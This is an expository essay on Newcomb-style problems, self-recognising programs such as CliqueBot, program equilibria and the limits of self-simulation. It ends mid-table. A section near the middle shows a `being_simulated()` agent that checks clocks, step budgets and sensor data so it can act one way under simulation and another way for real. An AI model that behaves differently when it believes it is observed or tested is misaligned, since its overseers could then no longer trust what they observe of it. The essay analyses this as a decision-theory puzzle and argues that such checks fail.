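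The objection does apply to a slightly different game, in which Omega announces what the simulation chose. Suppose the agent always does the opposite of what it hears. A simulation that hears it took one box will take both, and one that hears it took both will take one. Neither announcement can be true, although Omega can easily write down either. The post avoids this problem because its Omega does not reveal what the simulation chose.

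Omega's honesty causes a separate problem. Another participant pointed out that if Omega never lies, the simulated agent must also have heard a true report of an earlier simulation, which requires infinitely many simulations. The participant suggested that Omega instead announce that either it has already run a simulation of this problem, or the listener is that simulation and the real agent will face the problem later. This is true in both runs, so one simulation is enough. A further suggestion was to tell every agent that it may be simulated and to describe all the roles in the third person. The simulated agent never has to receive any money, because Omega can end the simulation once the agent has chosen.

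Telling an agent that it has a copy also changes its input. The *Lucky Omega Problem* deals with this by giving the copy the same message. Omega picks a program X at random and truthfully tells the player's program YES or NO, depending on whether X has the same source code. It always tells X YES. If the source code matches, both programs receive YES and the proposition applies. However, a program that receives YES cannot tell whether it is the player's program or X, and is much more likely to be X, since a random program hardly ever matches the player's.

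### Clocks, sensors and other clues

Some agents would prefer their inputs to differ. A participant in the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* proposed a program along these lines:

```
def agent(problem):
    if being_simulated():
        return "one"
    return "both"
```

If `being_simulated()` works, the simulation takes one box, the predictor fills the closed box, and the real agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The participant suggested that the function could compare the positions of stars, planets and satellites with historical records. It could also check whether cosmic rays flip bits in the computer's memory at a normal rate.

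The reply was that Omega is assumed to be able to simulate almost anything, including surroundings that match the agent's memory of the world. These problems also usually take place in a sealed room, where the agent cannot see the stars.

By the proposition, `being_simulated()` can return different values in the two runs only if something it reads differs between them. If the predictor has matched the input, memory, random bits, interpreter and budget, the function returns the same value in both, however cleverly the programmer wrote it. The agent then takes one box and gets $1 million if that value is True, or takes both and gets $1,000 if it is False.

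Matching the input can be difficult for the predictor, because it has to know what the agent's sensors will register later. A predictor that runs the simulation at nine o'clock for a choice at noon has to set the simulated clock to noon. If the program reads the clock twice, the interval between readings has to match the speed of the real machine, not the faster machine running the simulation. The step budget has to match too. An agent that knows it should have 10⁹ steps can call `steps_left()` at the start and conclude from a figure of 10⁶ that it is in the simulation.

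The participant who proposed `being_simulated()` accepted that Omega could defeat it by simulating a very large part of the universe or by altering the program. To prevent alterations, the participant suggested making the decision inside a function protected by homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data that it cannot read. This would make it hard to change the decision rule in a useful way, but a predictor that has the whole agent, including any keys, could still run an exact copy and record the answer.

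The participant also noted that an agent could exploit a predictor with unlimited computing power, for example by having the simulation factor the public key of Omega's bank account. Omega would have to limit the simulation's computing time to prevent this. If the real agent does not have the same limit, the problem of unequal computing time from the earlier example recurs.

### Identical source code, different compilers

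The proposition requires the same interpreter because source code must be interpreted or compiled before it can run, and the same code can behave differently under different interpreters or compilers. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture described a compiler that makes such a difference almost impossible to find by reading source code.

The altered compiler adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, which controls access to the computer. It also recognises the compiler's own source code, and when it compiles that, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. Without the second alteration, a programmer could remove the back door by deleting the extra instructions from the compiler's source code and recompiling. As Evan Jones explains, the attack needs a quine because the added code has to reproduce itself. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code, and every new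 compiler built with the altered one will still contain the alterations, although they appear in neither the compiler's source code nor the login program's.

A compiler could treat an agent in the same way. Suppose it recognises the agent's source code and swaps "one" and "both" in the machine code. If only the predictor uses this compiler, it will predict that an agent that takes one box will take both, and will leave the closed box empty. The agent can't detect the problem by comparing its source code with the predictor's copy, because the two are identical.

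If the predictor and the real agent both use the altered compiler, their answers still agree. Each run returns "both", so the agent gets $1,000 instead of the $1 million its programmer intended. The proposition requires the two interpreters to be the same, but not to be correct.

Comparing the compiled programs would reveal the swap, but it would also reject many matches over harmless differences, since the same compiler can produce different machine code with different settings. The comparison also wouldn't cover the processor, which interprets the machine code. At some level an agent has to assume that the two machines follow the same rules.

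A program can also run unaltered inside a larger program that changes what happens to its answer. The *Lucky Omega Problem* considers an agent that might be part of a program X, the rest of which does the opposite of what the agent chooses. The agent's source code contains its description of the problem as a string, so a text comparison covers the problem statement too. But an agent that might be part of X has little reason to believe that description, because Omega picked X's code at random.

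The post changes the rules to make these possibilities less important. The programming language gets a built-in function that returns the source code of the program that calls it. Omega strongly favours simple programs when it picks X, and the programmer makes the agent's code as short as possible, so the agent is unlikely to be running inside another program. The agent also cares about the result only if the problem it faces is the one described in its code, so it can act as though that description is true.

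### Comparing states while the program runs

An agent could compare its entire current state with the simulation's instead of checking each condition separately, but making the comparison changes the agent's state. Orseau and Ring make the general point that an agent that is part of its environment affects that environment whenever it computes anything.

Suppose a program has 1,000 memory cells and uses the last one to count how many it has checked. Its input includes a record of the simulation's memory, taken just before the simulation began the same comparison, when the counter was at 0. The first 999 cells match, but when the program reaches the last one, its own counter is at 999 and the recorded counter is at 0, so it reports a mismatch with a perfect copy. Leaving the counter out of the comparison would fix this example, but the check would no longer cover the whole memory. The program's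 position has also changed since the comparison began. Copying the record into memory first would not work, because 1,000 cells cannot hold both the 1,000 recorded values and the program's own variables.

Comparing starting configurations is easier. These consist of the text, the input, the random bits and the initial memory, which is often blank. None of them changes later, provided the program saves its input as it reads it. If they match, and the interpreter and budget do too, the proposition guarantees that every later configuration will match, so the agent does not need to inspect the later ones.

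A program that has been running for a long time may have no record of how it started. It can instead save its memory contents, position and unread input at a checkpoint, a fixed point in the code, and store them where it will not overwrite them. The simulation runs the same code and saves its own state at the same point. The proof then works from the checkpoint instead of the start, provided both runs have the same number of steps left. Earlier differences do not matter if they are gone by the checkpoint. For example, if `runs` began at 3 in one run and 7 in the other, but both set it to 0 before the checkpoint, their saved states can still be equal.

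Comparing the two runs must not make them differ. If the real agent receives the simulation's saved state but the simulation receives nothing, their inputs differ, so a match at the checkpoint does not guarantee that their final answers will agree. The predictor can prevent this by pausing the simulation at the checkpoint, copying its state, and giving that copy to both runs before they continue.

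## Checking for a copy with limited time and memory

An agent that has rebuilt its own source code can compare it with another text in a short, predictable time. Running a copy to find out what it will do is much harder, and an agent that tries to run a copy of itself to the end never finishes. An agent with limited time and memory should therefore compare texts before it simulates anything.

### The cost of comparing two texts

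Suppose the agent's source code has 10,000 characters. The agent first compares the lengths of the two texts. If the lengths match, it reads both texts from the beginning and stops at the first difference. At each position it reads two characters, compares them, moves on and checks for the end, which takes about five steps.

| The other text | Characters compared | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Has a different length | 0 | a few |
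| Has the same length and differs at character 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Differs only at the last character | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Is identical | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Most mismatches show up early, but confirming a match always takes all 50,000 steps, or 5% of a million-step budget. The number of steps is proportional to the length of the text on any machine that can read both texts side by side. A single-tape Turing machine has to carry each character to the other text and come back, a round trip of 20,000 cells, so the same comparison takes about 200 million steps.

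Stopping early is risky because an agent that checks only the first 9,000 characters of a 10,000-character program will accept one whose last line reverses its answer. Checking 1,000 random positions is no better against small changes, since it misses a single altered character 90% of the time.

A hash can shorten some comparisons. The widely used function SHA-256 reduces any text to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Computing the hash still requires reading the whole text, so it saves no work for an agent that faces one opponent. It does help a tournament organiser looking for identical programs among 1,000 entries of 10,000 characters each. Comparing all 499,500 pairs directly could take five billion character comparisons. Hashing every entry once requires reading 10 million characters, and comparing the hashes takes at most another 32 million comparisons.

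Different texts can have the same hash, because there are far more texts than hashes. With a good 256-bit function this will not happen by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to cause it. Short hashes are unsafe. If a CliqueBot compared 32-bit hashes, an opponent could write a program that always defects and change a comment in it until the hash matched, which would take about four billion attempts. Longer hashes can also become unsafe as researchers find better attacks. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same 160-bit SHA-1 hash. The agent also has to compute its opponent's hash itself or get it from a trusted source, because a defector can report CliqueBot's hash as its own.

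### Why a program cannot run itself to the end

Consider an agent that tries to learn its own choice by running its own source code, `me`, on the problem in front of it:

```
def agent(problem):
    return run(me, problem)
```

The copy starts a copy of its own, and so on without end. Suppose the program finished after T steps. It spends at least one step before the simulation begins, and the simulation takes at least T steps, so T would have to be at least T + 1.

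A step limit ends the regress, but the agent still does not learn its answer in advance. Let `run_for` stop a simulation after T simulated steps and return `None` if there is no answer by then. The next program simulates itself and does the opposite of what it sees:

```
def agent(problem):
    forecast = run_for(me, problem, T)
    if forecast == "one":
        return "both"
    return "one"
```

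This program cannot finish within T steps. If it returned "one" in that time, `run_for` would report "one" and the program would return "both". If it returned "both" in that time, `run_for` would report "both" and the program would return "one". Both cases are contradictions, so the simulation always runs out of time, `forecast` is `None`, and the program returns "one" after more than T steps.

This is a diagonal argument, like the Waterloo proof described earlier. That proof concerns programs that may run forever, but the version with a time limit applies even to programs that are certain to halt, whose output anyone can find by waiting. No general method can always give their output before they finish, because a program could apply the method to itself and then output something different from the method's answer.

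Some programs can still determine their output early. For example, a program might spend a billion steps on other work, be certain to halt normally, and contain only one return statement, `return "one"`. It can find its output at the start by scanning its own source code. A forecasting function can also be correct about many programs if it can return "don't know" for others.

An agent that finds an exact match does not need a forecast, because it knows that the copy's answer will equal its own.

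### The time hierarchy theorem

Simulation is slower than running a program directly, because for each step the interpreter has to find the next instruction, carry it out on the simulated memory and update the step counter. On an ordinary computer this multiplies the running time by a roughly constant factor. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that one fixed Turing machine with several tapes can simulate T steps of any other in time proportional to T log T.

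The time hierarchy theorem combines this overhead with the diagonal argument. Juris Hartmanis and Stearns proved the first version in 1965.

**Theorem.** Let f(n) and g(n) be time limits for inputs of length n. Suppose a machine can count off f(n) steps in time proportional to f(n), and that g(n) log g(n) / f(n) tends to 0 as n grows. Then multi-tape Turing machines can solve some yes-or-no problem in time proportional to f(n) but not in time proportional to g(n).

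**Proof sketch.** Let D be a program that receives a text p, runs p on p, and stops after f(n) of its own steps. If p has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers no. Now suppose that a program q gave the same answers as D in time proportional to g(n). Adding comments to q makes its text longer without changing what it does. Once the text is long enough, D has time to finish simulating q on it, and gives the opposite answer. So q does not agree with D after all. ∎

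Some problems can be solved in time proportional to n³ but not n². No predictor limited to n² time can correctly forecast every agent that is allowed n³ time, because one such agent could solve one of these problems and output the answers. Forecasting those answers correctly would solve the problem within n² time.

### How far behind a self-simulation runs

Suppose an interpreter takes 20 steps to simulate one step of a program. A program that uses it to replay its own history can have replayed at most 50,000 steps by step 1,000,000. If the program spent its first 40,000 steps rebuilding its source code, the remaining 960,000 steps take the replay to step 48,000. By then, the simulated copy has also rebuilt its source code and begun a replay.

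| Run | Steps completed | Current activity |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 1,000,000 | replaying its history |
| The copy it simulates | 48,000 | replaying its history |
| The copy inside that copy | 400 | rebuilding its source code |

The program falls further behind as it runs. At step 2,000,000 it has replayed 98,000 steps, so the gap has grown from 952,000 steps to 1,902,000. A faster processor does not help, because it speeds up the history and the replay equally. To keep up, a predictor needs a separate machine at least 20 times as fast.

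These figures assume a step-by-step replay. A program can sometimes skip steps, for instance by replacing a loop that adds the numbers up to ten million with the formula for the sum. The diagonal argument shows that no collection of such shortcuts lets every program predict its own output before producing it.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute studies an extreme case in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*: a computer that simulates the whole universe it is part of, including itself. He uses Kleene's recursion theorem to show that this is possible, despite the apparent regress of simulations within simulations, if the universe's evolution is computable and the universe contains a computer able to run any program.

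Let f(x, y) be the complete state of the universe at a chosen time t, if the computer starts with program x and its surroundings start in state y. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e such that e(y) = f(e, y). When the computer runs e, it eventually outputs the state of the universe at time t, including its own memory partway through the calculation.

Wolpert also proves that the computer must finish after time t. If its output were ready at time t, the output would be the contents of its memory at that time. But the output has to describe both those contents and the surroundings, so it would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

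In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer counts up to t and leaves the rest of its memory unchanged, so it knows what its memory held at time t without replaying anything. It only has to work out the state of its surroundings. Wolpert calls this a mild kind of cheating. In a more demanding version, the computer calculates one past state of the universe after another, finishing each calculation after the moment it describes. An agent could likewise reconstruct what its memory held at step 50,000, but it could not use this method to predict its decision before making it.

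### How much memory a simulation needs

As the example with 1,000 memory cells showed, a program cannot store a copy of its whole memory alongside its own variables. Compressing the copy does not help in general. Suppose a machine has 8,000,000 bits of memory (one megabyte) and a simulator needs 8,000 of them for its own variables. With any compression method, the remaining 7,992,000 bits can represent at most one in every 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the machine's possible memory contents.

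A starting configuration is usually one of the exceptions. If the memory holds a 10,000-character program and is otherwise blank, a full description consists of the program's 80,000 bits and the number of blank bits, 7,920,000, which takes 23 bits to write. A quine can produce the 80,000 bits itself, so it can always set up the start of its own run if it has a little space to spare.

As the copy runs, it writes over its blanks, and the simulator has to store what it writes. In the example with a slowdown of 20, the memory needed grows slowly. Suppose each layer of simulation needs 168,000 bits: 80,000 for the program, 80,000 for the rebuilt text and 8,000 for the simulator's variables. At step 1,000,000 there are three layers, and together they need at most 504,000 bits. The fourth begins at about step 16.8 million, and each further layer takes about 20 times as long to reach as the one before.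 The machine could hold 47 layers, but no real computer would run long enough to fill them.

A program that does replay most of its run also faces a memory problem. Suppose its memory use peaks at m bits. To replay that moment later, it would have to store those m bits plus the simulator's variables, which would exceed its peak unless the peak contents happen to compress well. Wolpert's computer avoids this problem because its memory can grow by any finite amount, as often as necessary. Agents with fixed hardware cannot do this, and Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent cannot have more memory or computing power than its environment provides.

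### Step limits and default actions

The simplest remedy is to limit every simulation and choose an action in advance for when the limit runs out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could compare texts first and simulate only opponents that fail the comparison:

```
def agent(other):
    if other == me:
        return "C"
    reply = run_for(other, me, 100000)
    if reply == "C":
        return "C"
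    return "D"
```

Against an exact copy, this agent cooperates after the 50,000-step comparison and never starts a simulation. If the other program has one extra comment, the texts differ, so each program simulates the other. The simulated program begins a simulation of its own, which would take 2,000,000 steps, but the limit stops it after 100,000. Both programs get `None` and defect, although each would have cooperated if its simulation had shown the other cooperating. Raising both limits to a million doesn't change the outcome, because each simulated program would then need 20 million steps.

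The programmer could make C the default instead, and these two programs would cooperate. But an opponent could then waste 100,000 steps and defect, earning 5 while the agent gets 0. With a fixed limit, any default mishandles either slow cooperators or slow defectors. Stopping simulations at random, which a later section describes, avoids this choice.

### Dividing the time between searching and acting

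An agent that searches for a good plan can run out of time before it carries the plan out. Kosoy's forum post *Identity and quining in UDT* divides the time between searching and acting in advance. The post begins with a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses a table listing an output for every possible input. Even for 100-bit inputs, such a table would have about 10³⁰ entries, far too many to use, so Kosoy has the agent search for a program that computes the outputs instead.

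This creates a new regress, because the best program might be one that carries out the same search. Kosoy's equation 4′ prevents it with an explicit time limit. If the agent has 10⁹ steps in total, it might spend 9 × 10⁸ comparing candidate programs and the remaining 10⁸ running the winner on its input. It evaluates each candidate as if the candidate did nothing for the first 9 × 10⁸ steps and then ran for 10⁸. A candidate that needs more than 10⁸ steps to answer gets no credit for that answer.

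The drawback, noted in the post, is that the agent ignores its actual input during the search. It spends 900 million steps preparing for every possible problem, even if the one it faces is trivial. The agent could save this time by considering only the input it received, but it would then fail in problems where its payoff depends on what it would have done with a different input.

An agent that checks for copies can divide its time the same way. If it reserves 100,000 of its million steps for rebuilding and comparing texts, even a long search will leave enough steps to finish the comparison.

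### Charging for each step

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, replaces the hard limit with a charge. A player whose program takes t steps receives its usual payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a value of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of the time. At that rate, a payoff of $1 million shrinks as follows:

| Steps used | Amount received |
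|---|---|
| 10⁶ | $999,999 |
| 10⁹ | about $999,000 |
| 10¹² | about $368,000 |
| 10¹³ | about $45 |

Comparing two texts takes 50,000 steps, which cost five cents. An agent that needed more than about 7 × 10¹² steps to win the $1 million would do better to take $1,000 immediately.

Fortnow argues that reducing the payoff gradually as a program runs also fits people's preferences better than a deadline does, since few people would be happy with an answer after an hour but miserable if it took 61 minutes. Every additional 1,000 steps reduces the payoff by the same proportion.

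A program that never halts gets a payoff of zero, so players can use ordinary programming languages with loops, which Tennenholtz had to forbid. In Fortnow's construction, each program first checks whether the other has the expected text. If it does, the program plays its part of an agreed plan. If not, it simulates the other program and chooses the action that hurts that player most. An opponent that departs from the agreed text therefore either halts and is punished or never halts and gets zero. The text check keeps the two agreed programs from simulating each other forever.

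The same construction works in a game where two players each name an integer, the larger number wins $100, and equal numbers win $50 each. This game has no ordinary equilibrium, because whatever one player does, the other can do better by naming a larger number. Fortnow's programs name 1 if the texts are as expected, and otherwise simulate the opponent and add one to its number. Each player receives just under $50, and a player who submits any other program gets zero. Fortnow and Santhanam's *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) studies discounted games in which the programs do not read each other's code. It finds that as the discount per step shrinks, every equilibrium of the integer game that persists gives both players a payoff that tends to zero.

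Even a tiny penalty for computation time can make checking pointless. In one of Fortnow's examples, the first player can guarantee a payoff of 1 with a particular action and can never get more. Any time spent comparing texts reduces that payoff, so the first player acts at once, and agreements that depend on the comparison fail. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show more generally that a game may have no equilibrium once computation reduces players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. If drawing a random number carries a larger penalty than always playing rock, a player facing a random opponent will always play rock, and the opponent will then switch to paper.

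### When the predictor is too weak to run the agent

So far the predictor has had enough time to run the agent. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor has too little time. Suppose the predictor can run for 10⁶ steps, while the agent can run for 10⁹ and may use most of them. The predictor can read the agent's source code and reason about it, but cannot run it to the end.

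The agent, however, can run the predictor, which takes at most 20 million steps with a slowdown of 20. The agent then has the forecast before it chooses, and whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor can determine from the source code that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The one-line program `return "one"` gets $1 million, because even a very weak predictor can predict its choice.

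Checking for an exact copy does not help the strong agent. It may find its own source code in the predictor's input, but the predictor only reads that code and never completes a run of it, so there is no second run whose output must equal the agent's own. If the predictor did simulate the agent in full, an agent that tried to simulate the predictor would start the endless regress and never learn the forecast. With a weak predictor, the agent can finish the simulation and learn the forecast, and it does worse as a result.

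The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal model of the problem, which it credits to Vladimir Slepnev, and a similar case in which the agent succeeds. The predictor and the agent both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with no limit on proof length. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory (ZFC) but only considers proofs up to a certain length. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

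| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited length | PA, unlimited length | takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| PA, unlimited length | ZFC, limited length | takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can prove that the predictor will forecast one box exactly when the agent takes one box. Taking one box therefore pays $1 million, and the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff. In the second case, the agent has time to follow the predictor's whole calculation and determine whether the closed box is full. It can then prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 or $1,000, depending on the result. The predictor proves in advance that the agent will take both boxes either way, so it leaves the closed box empty.

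Proving each step of a calculation can take much longer than running it. A commenter on the post observed that the obvious proof writes out the contents of the tape at every step. After a million steps the tape may hold a million symbols, so the proof could need around half a trillion symbols. The problem remains even without time limits. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* replaces the limited searches with oracles, imaginary devices that correctly answer questions about which programs halt. An agent with a more powerful oracle than the predictor's still takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty.

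Defenders of causal decision theory would say the strong agent is not making a mistake, since an agent that has worked out the forecast is in the same position as one that can see into the box. Another commenter suggested that taking both boxes may be right in the formal model because the agent cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and so has no grounds to trust the forecast. The same commenter was still troubled that the agent can prove taking one box would pay $0 only because it will not take one box, since an "if-then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

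People who think the agent should get the million suggest that it decide before simulating the predictor. It would use a small part of its allotted steps on general reasoning that the predictor can follow, conclude that agents who take one box find it full, and stop. This works if the programmer knows in advance how long to let the agent think. Nobody in these discussions gives a general rule for when an agent should leave its remaining steps unused.

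A more elaborate proposal uses the diagonal argument. The predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent spends its first M steps looking for a proof that the predictor will forecast one box. If it finds such a proof, it takes both boxes, which would make the forecast wrong. A predictor that proves only true statements never forecasts wrongly, so the agent cannot find the proof within M steps. It therefore stays uncertain about the forecast long enough to reason that taking one box leads to $1 million. M has to be smaller than the number of steps needed to simulate the predictor, so this version also depends on deciding early.

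Wei Dai raised a related difficulty in the discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT*. Kosoy's agent evaluates its options partly by considering what the program that created it would have produced. If the agent is powerful enough to run that program, it already knows the output and has to reason about alternatives it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested that the agent estimate the consequences of each option with only as much computation as its creator had, and use its extra power to compare more options. In Drescher's problem, the agent would then judge the forecast as a reasoner with 10⁶ steps would, and so would not treat it as settled. Kosoy offered this as a possible solution that needed more thought.

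## Using an exact match in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The five-line program that compares its own text with another program's can play the Prisoner's Dilemma if its last line prints C or D instead of 1 or 0.

### CliqueBot in full

```
import sys
s = 'import sys\ns = %r\nme = s %% s\nother = sys.stdin.read()\nprint("C" if other == me else "D")\n'
me = s % s
other = sys.stdin.read()
print("C" if other == me else "D")
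```

The file is 184 characters long, and the shared computer runs it with the opponent's source code as input. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named such a program CliqueBot, after the "clique" of its identical copies. CliqueBot always halts because it never runs the opponent or tries to predict its move.

### Why neither player gains by switching

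A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

**Proposition.** With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots are in equilibrium, and each player earns 3.

**Proof.** Let K be CliqueBot's text. Then run(K ‖ q) is C if q = K and D for every other q. If both players submit K, the actions are (C, C) and each player earns 3. Now suppose one player submits a different text q. The other player's K returns D, so the player who switched earns 1 if q returns D and 0 if q returns C. If q chooses at random, its average lies between these. The player therefore earns at most 1, which is less than 3. ∎

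The proof assumes only that q differs from K. Even if q simulates K, searches for proofs or runs on a much faster machine, K will still defect. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with K, which cooperates in return.

Defecting still pays more than cooperating against any fixed action. But a player who switches programs may also change what the other program does, as a comparison with DefectBot, the program that always defects, makes clear:

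| | Other submits CliqueBot | Other submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Submit CliqueBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Submit DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since nobody can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects. The proposition therefore shows that mutual cooperation is stable, but not that players will reach it.

No program, including CliqueBot, is the best reply to every opponent. For any program p, someone could write an opponent that defects against the exact text of p and cooperates with everything else. A player who submits p against that opponent gets at most 1, while a player who submits a defecting program with a different text gets 5.

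### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

R. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and learned of McAfee's article just before going to print.

Howard called the strategy MIRROR and wrote the recognition test both in English and as a 37-line BASIC program. The first eighteen lines run the test, the next eighteen store copies of them as data, and the last marks the end. The program rebuilds its text one line at a time, so it never has to hold the full text in memory. It goes through the stored data twice, checking the opponent's instructions on the first pass and the opponent's data on the second, and stops at the first line that differs.

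Howard also asked how MIRROR would fare in a population. In an imaginary tournament, every player meets every other player once. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. With five MIRROR players and five defectors, each MIRROR player earns 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each defector, for a total of 13, while each defector earns 9. A single MIRROR player among nine defectors would also earn 9, so MIRROR does better than defecting only if at least one other player uses it. Once every player uses MIRROR, a small group of newcomers with another program does worse than the rest and dies out.

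The economist Ken Binmore came up with the idea of players who can read each other's programs, and imagined the players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

Rubinstein's (1998) *Computability Constraints in Games*, a chapter in a book on bounded rationality, turned the idea into a game in which each player chooses a Turing machine. Each machine receives a description of the other and returns an action. If a machine fails to halt or returns anything other than an available action, its player takes a preset default action. A pair of self-recognising machines is an equilibrium of this game, although defecting is still the better action in the dilemma itself.

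Rubinstein compares this with two other ways a player might justify cooperating. The first is to cooperate if and only if the opponent does, but two players who follow that rule could both cooperate or both defect, and the rule does not determine which. The second is to cooperate because the opponent would otherwise defect, which requires the opponent to know the player's intentions. A machine that cooperates if and only if its opponent is the same machine avoids both problems because it only has to inspect a text.

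Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players and to programs that choose at random, defined a grammar for the permitted programs, and introduced the term "program equilibrium". The paper's main theorem describes every payoff that players can get in such an equilibrium.

### Other outcomes from the same test

In a repeated game, players can enforce an agreement by using later rounds to punish anyone who breaks it. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. A one-round game has no later rounds, but a program that reads the other player's source code can detect a departure from the agreement before either player acts and punish it in the same round.

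The maximum punishment depends on the game. A player's threat value is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, assuming the player responds to their actions as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player facing certain defection can get 1 by defecting too.

**Theorem (Tennenholtz).** The payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that players can obtain by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and that give every player at least their threat value.

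The programs that prove it are CliqueBots with different instructions after the comparison. Suppose two players agree that player 1 will always cooperate and player 2 will cooperate half the time. Both submit a program containing the following lines, with `me` built as before:

```
agreed = {1: 1.0, 2: 0.5}

def agent(other, role):
    if other == me:
        return agreed[role]      # probability of cooperating
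    return 0.0
```

Each program receives its player number, 1 or 2. On average, player 1 earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and player 2 earns (3 + 5)/2 = 4. If either player submits a different text, the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Player 1 would prefer an agreement worth 3 to each player, but cannot get it unless player 2 also switches.

No equilibrium can give a player less than the threat value. With two players, each can secure that amount by submitting a program that ignores the other program's text and plays the safest mixture of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means always defecting, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1.

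With more players, Tennenholtz's program compares its text with each of the others. If one differs, the remaining programs play the combination of actions that holds the differing program's owner to the threat value. This deters any single player from switching programs, but two players who switch together may both gain.

The theorem also leaves out payoffs that require a shared coin toss. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose a or b. They earn 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. If both followed the same fair coin toss, choosing a on heads and b on tails, they would average 1.5 each. Players who randomise separately cannot both average 1.5, because they sometimes choose differently. Tennenholtz leaves mixtures of programs for further study.

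### Two copies that are already running

Nothing so far requires an unusual theory of choice. Players choose their programs before play, and each program affects what the other does because the other reads it. Under CDT, a player who expects the opponent to submit CliqueBot should therefore submit CliqueBot too.

The situation is different when the agents facing the dilemma are the programs themselves. Suppose someone copies a deterministic program while it is running, places the two copies on distant computers and gives them identical inputs. Each copy wants money only for itself. It can either send $1,000,000 to the other copy, at no cost to itself, or take $1,000. If both send, each gets $1,000,000. If both take, each gets $1,000. If only one sends, the sender gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. These are the four payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

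Both copies know that they match in text, memory, input and everything else that affects their output, so both know they will give the same answer. People disagree about whether this gives either copy a reason to send the money.

According to CDT, it does not, for the same reason that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a copy assigns a 1% probability to the other sending. By CDT's calculation, sending is then worth 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, and taking is worth $11,000. Taking is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability. On this view, a copy that sends the money gives itself good news about what the other has done but does not cause it. The philosopher David Lewis called this "managing the news".

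Those who favour sending object to the figure of $10,000. A copy that is certain of the match should expect $1 million if it sends, because the other copy will have sent too, and $1,000 if it takes. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen them, so it recommends sending. TDT and UDT also recommend sending, because a single computation produces both copies' answers.

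A defender of CDT can reply that the $10,000 measures what sending would achieve with the other copy's choice held fixed, and was never meant as a forecast. CDT holds fixed whatever an act cannot cause. The critic answers, as Yudkowsky does about Newcomb's problem, that the comparison relies on outcomes that cannot occur.

It is harder for defenders of CDT to argue here that the problem rewards irrational people, because the twins face no predictor and nobody rewards them for reasoning in a particular way. CDT's advice also stays the same if a twin doesn't know which copy it is, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

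CDT does recommend cooperation if the program can choose before it is copied. By rewriting itself to send, the program would cause both later copies to send, and each would receive $1 million. Defenders of CDT can accept this and still hold that a copy that has not been rewritten should take the $1,000. Their critics say that the argument from the match is just as good after the copying.

The program game shows the same gap. Suppose both players submit the same program, which chooses its move using CDT. Each run detects the exact match but calculates that its own move cannot affect the other's, so it defects, and each player gets 1. If the players themselves use CDT and expect each other to submit CliqueBot, they both submit CliqueBot and each get 3. CliqueBot follows an instruction to cooperate when the texts match, without any causal reasoning.

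Howard uses programs to avoid what the paper calls the "murky waters" of free will and backwards causation. The paper also answers the objection that two players with the same program are one individual and so face no dilemma. MIRROR players count only their own points. If they were one individual, each would care about the sum of their payoffs, which in Howard's game is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating would be better whatever the other did. Howard adds that two programs could share the routine they use for the dilemma but differ in everything else, including their records of past games, much as human twins are separate people.

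### One extra space

Howard saw that anyone could make another self-recognising program by inserting extra spaces into one line and changing the stored data to match. The new program would cooperate with its own copies and defect against the original. Nakayama points out in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* that a self-recognising program by definition cannot cooperate with a program that differs from it even slightly.

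Suppose ten players all submit CliqueBots and each plays the other nine once. If five use one spelling and five use another, each CliqueBot faces four exact copies of itself and five programs with the other spelling. Its average payoff is (4 × 3 + 5 × 1)/9 = 17/9, or about 1.89.

| Texts submitted by the ten players | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|
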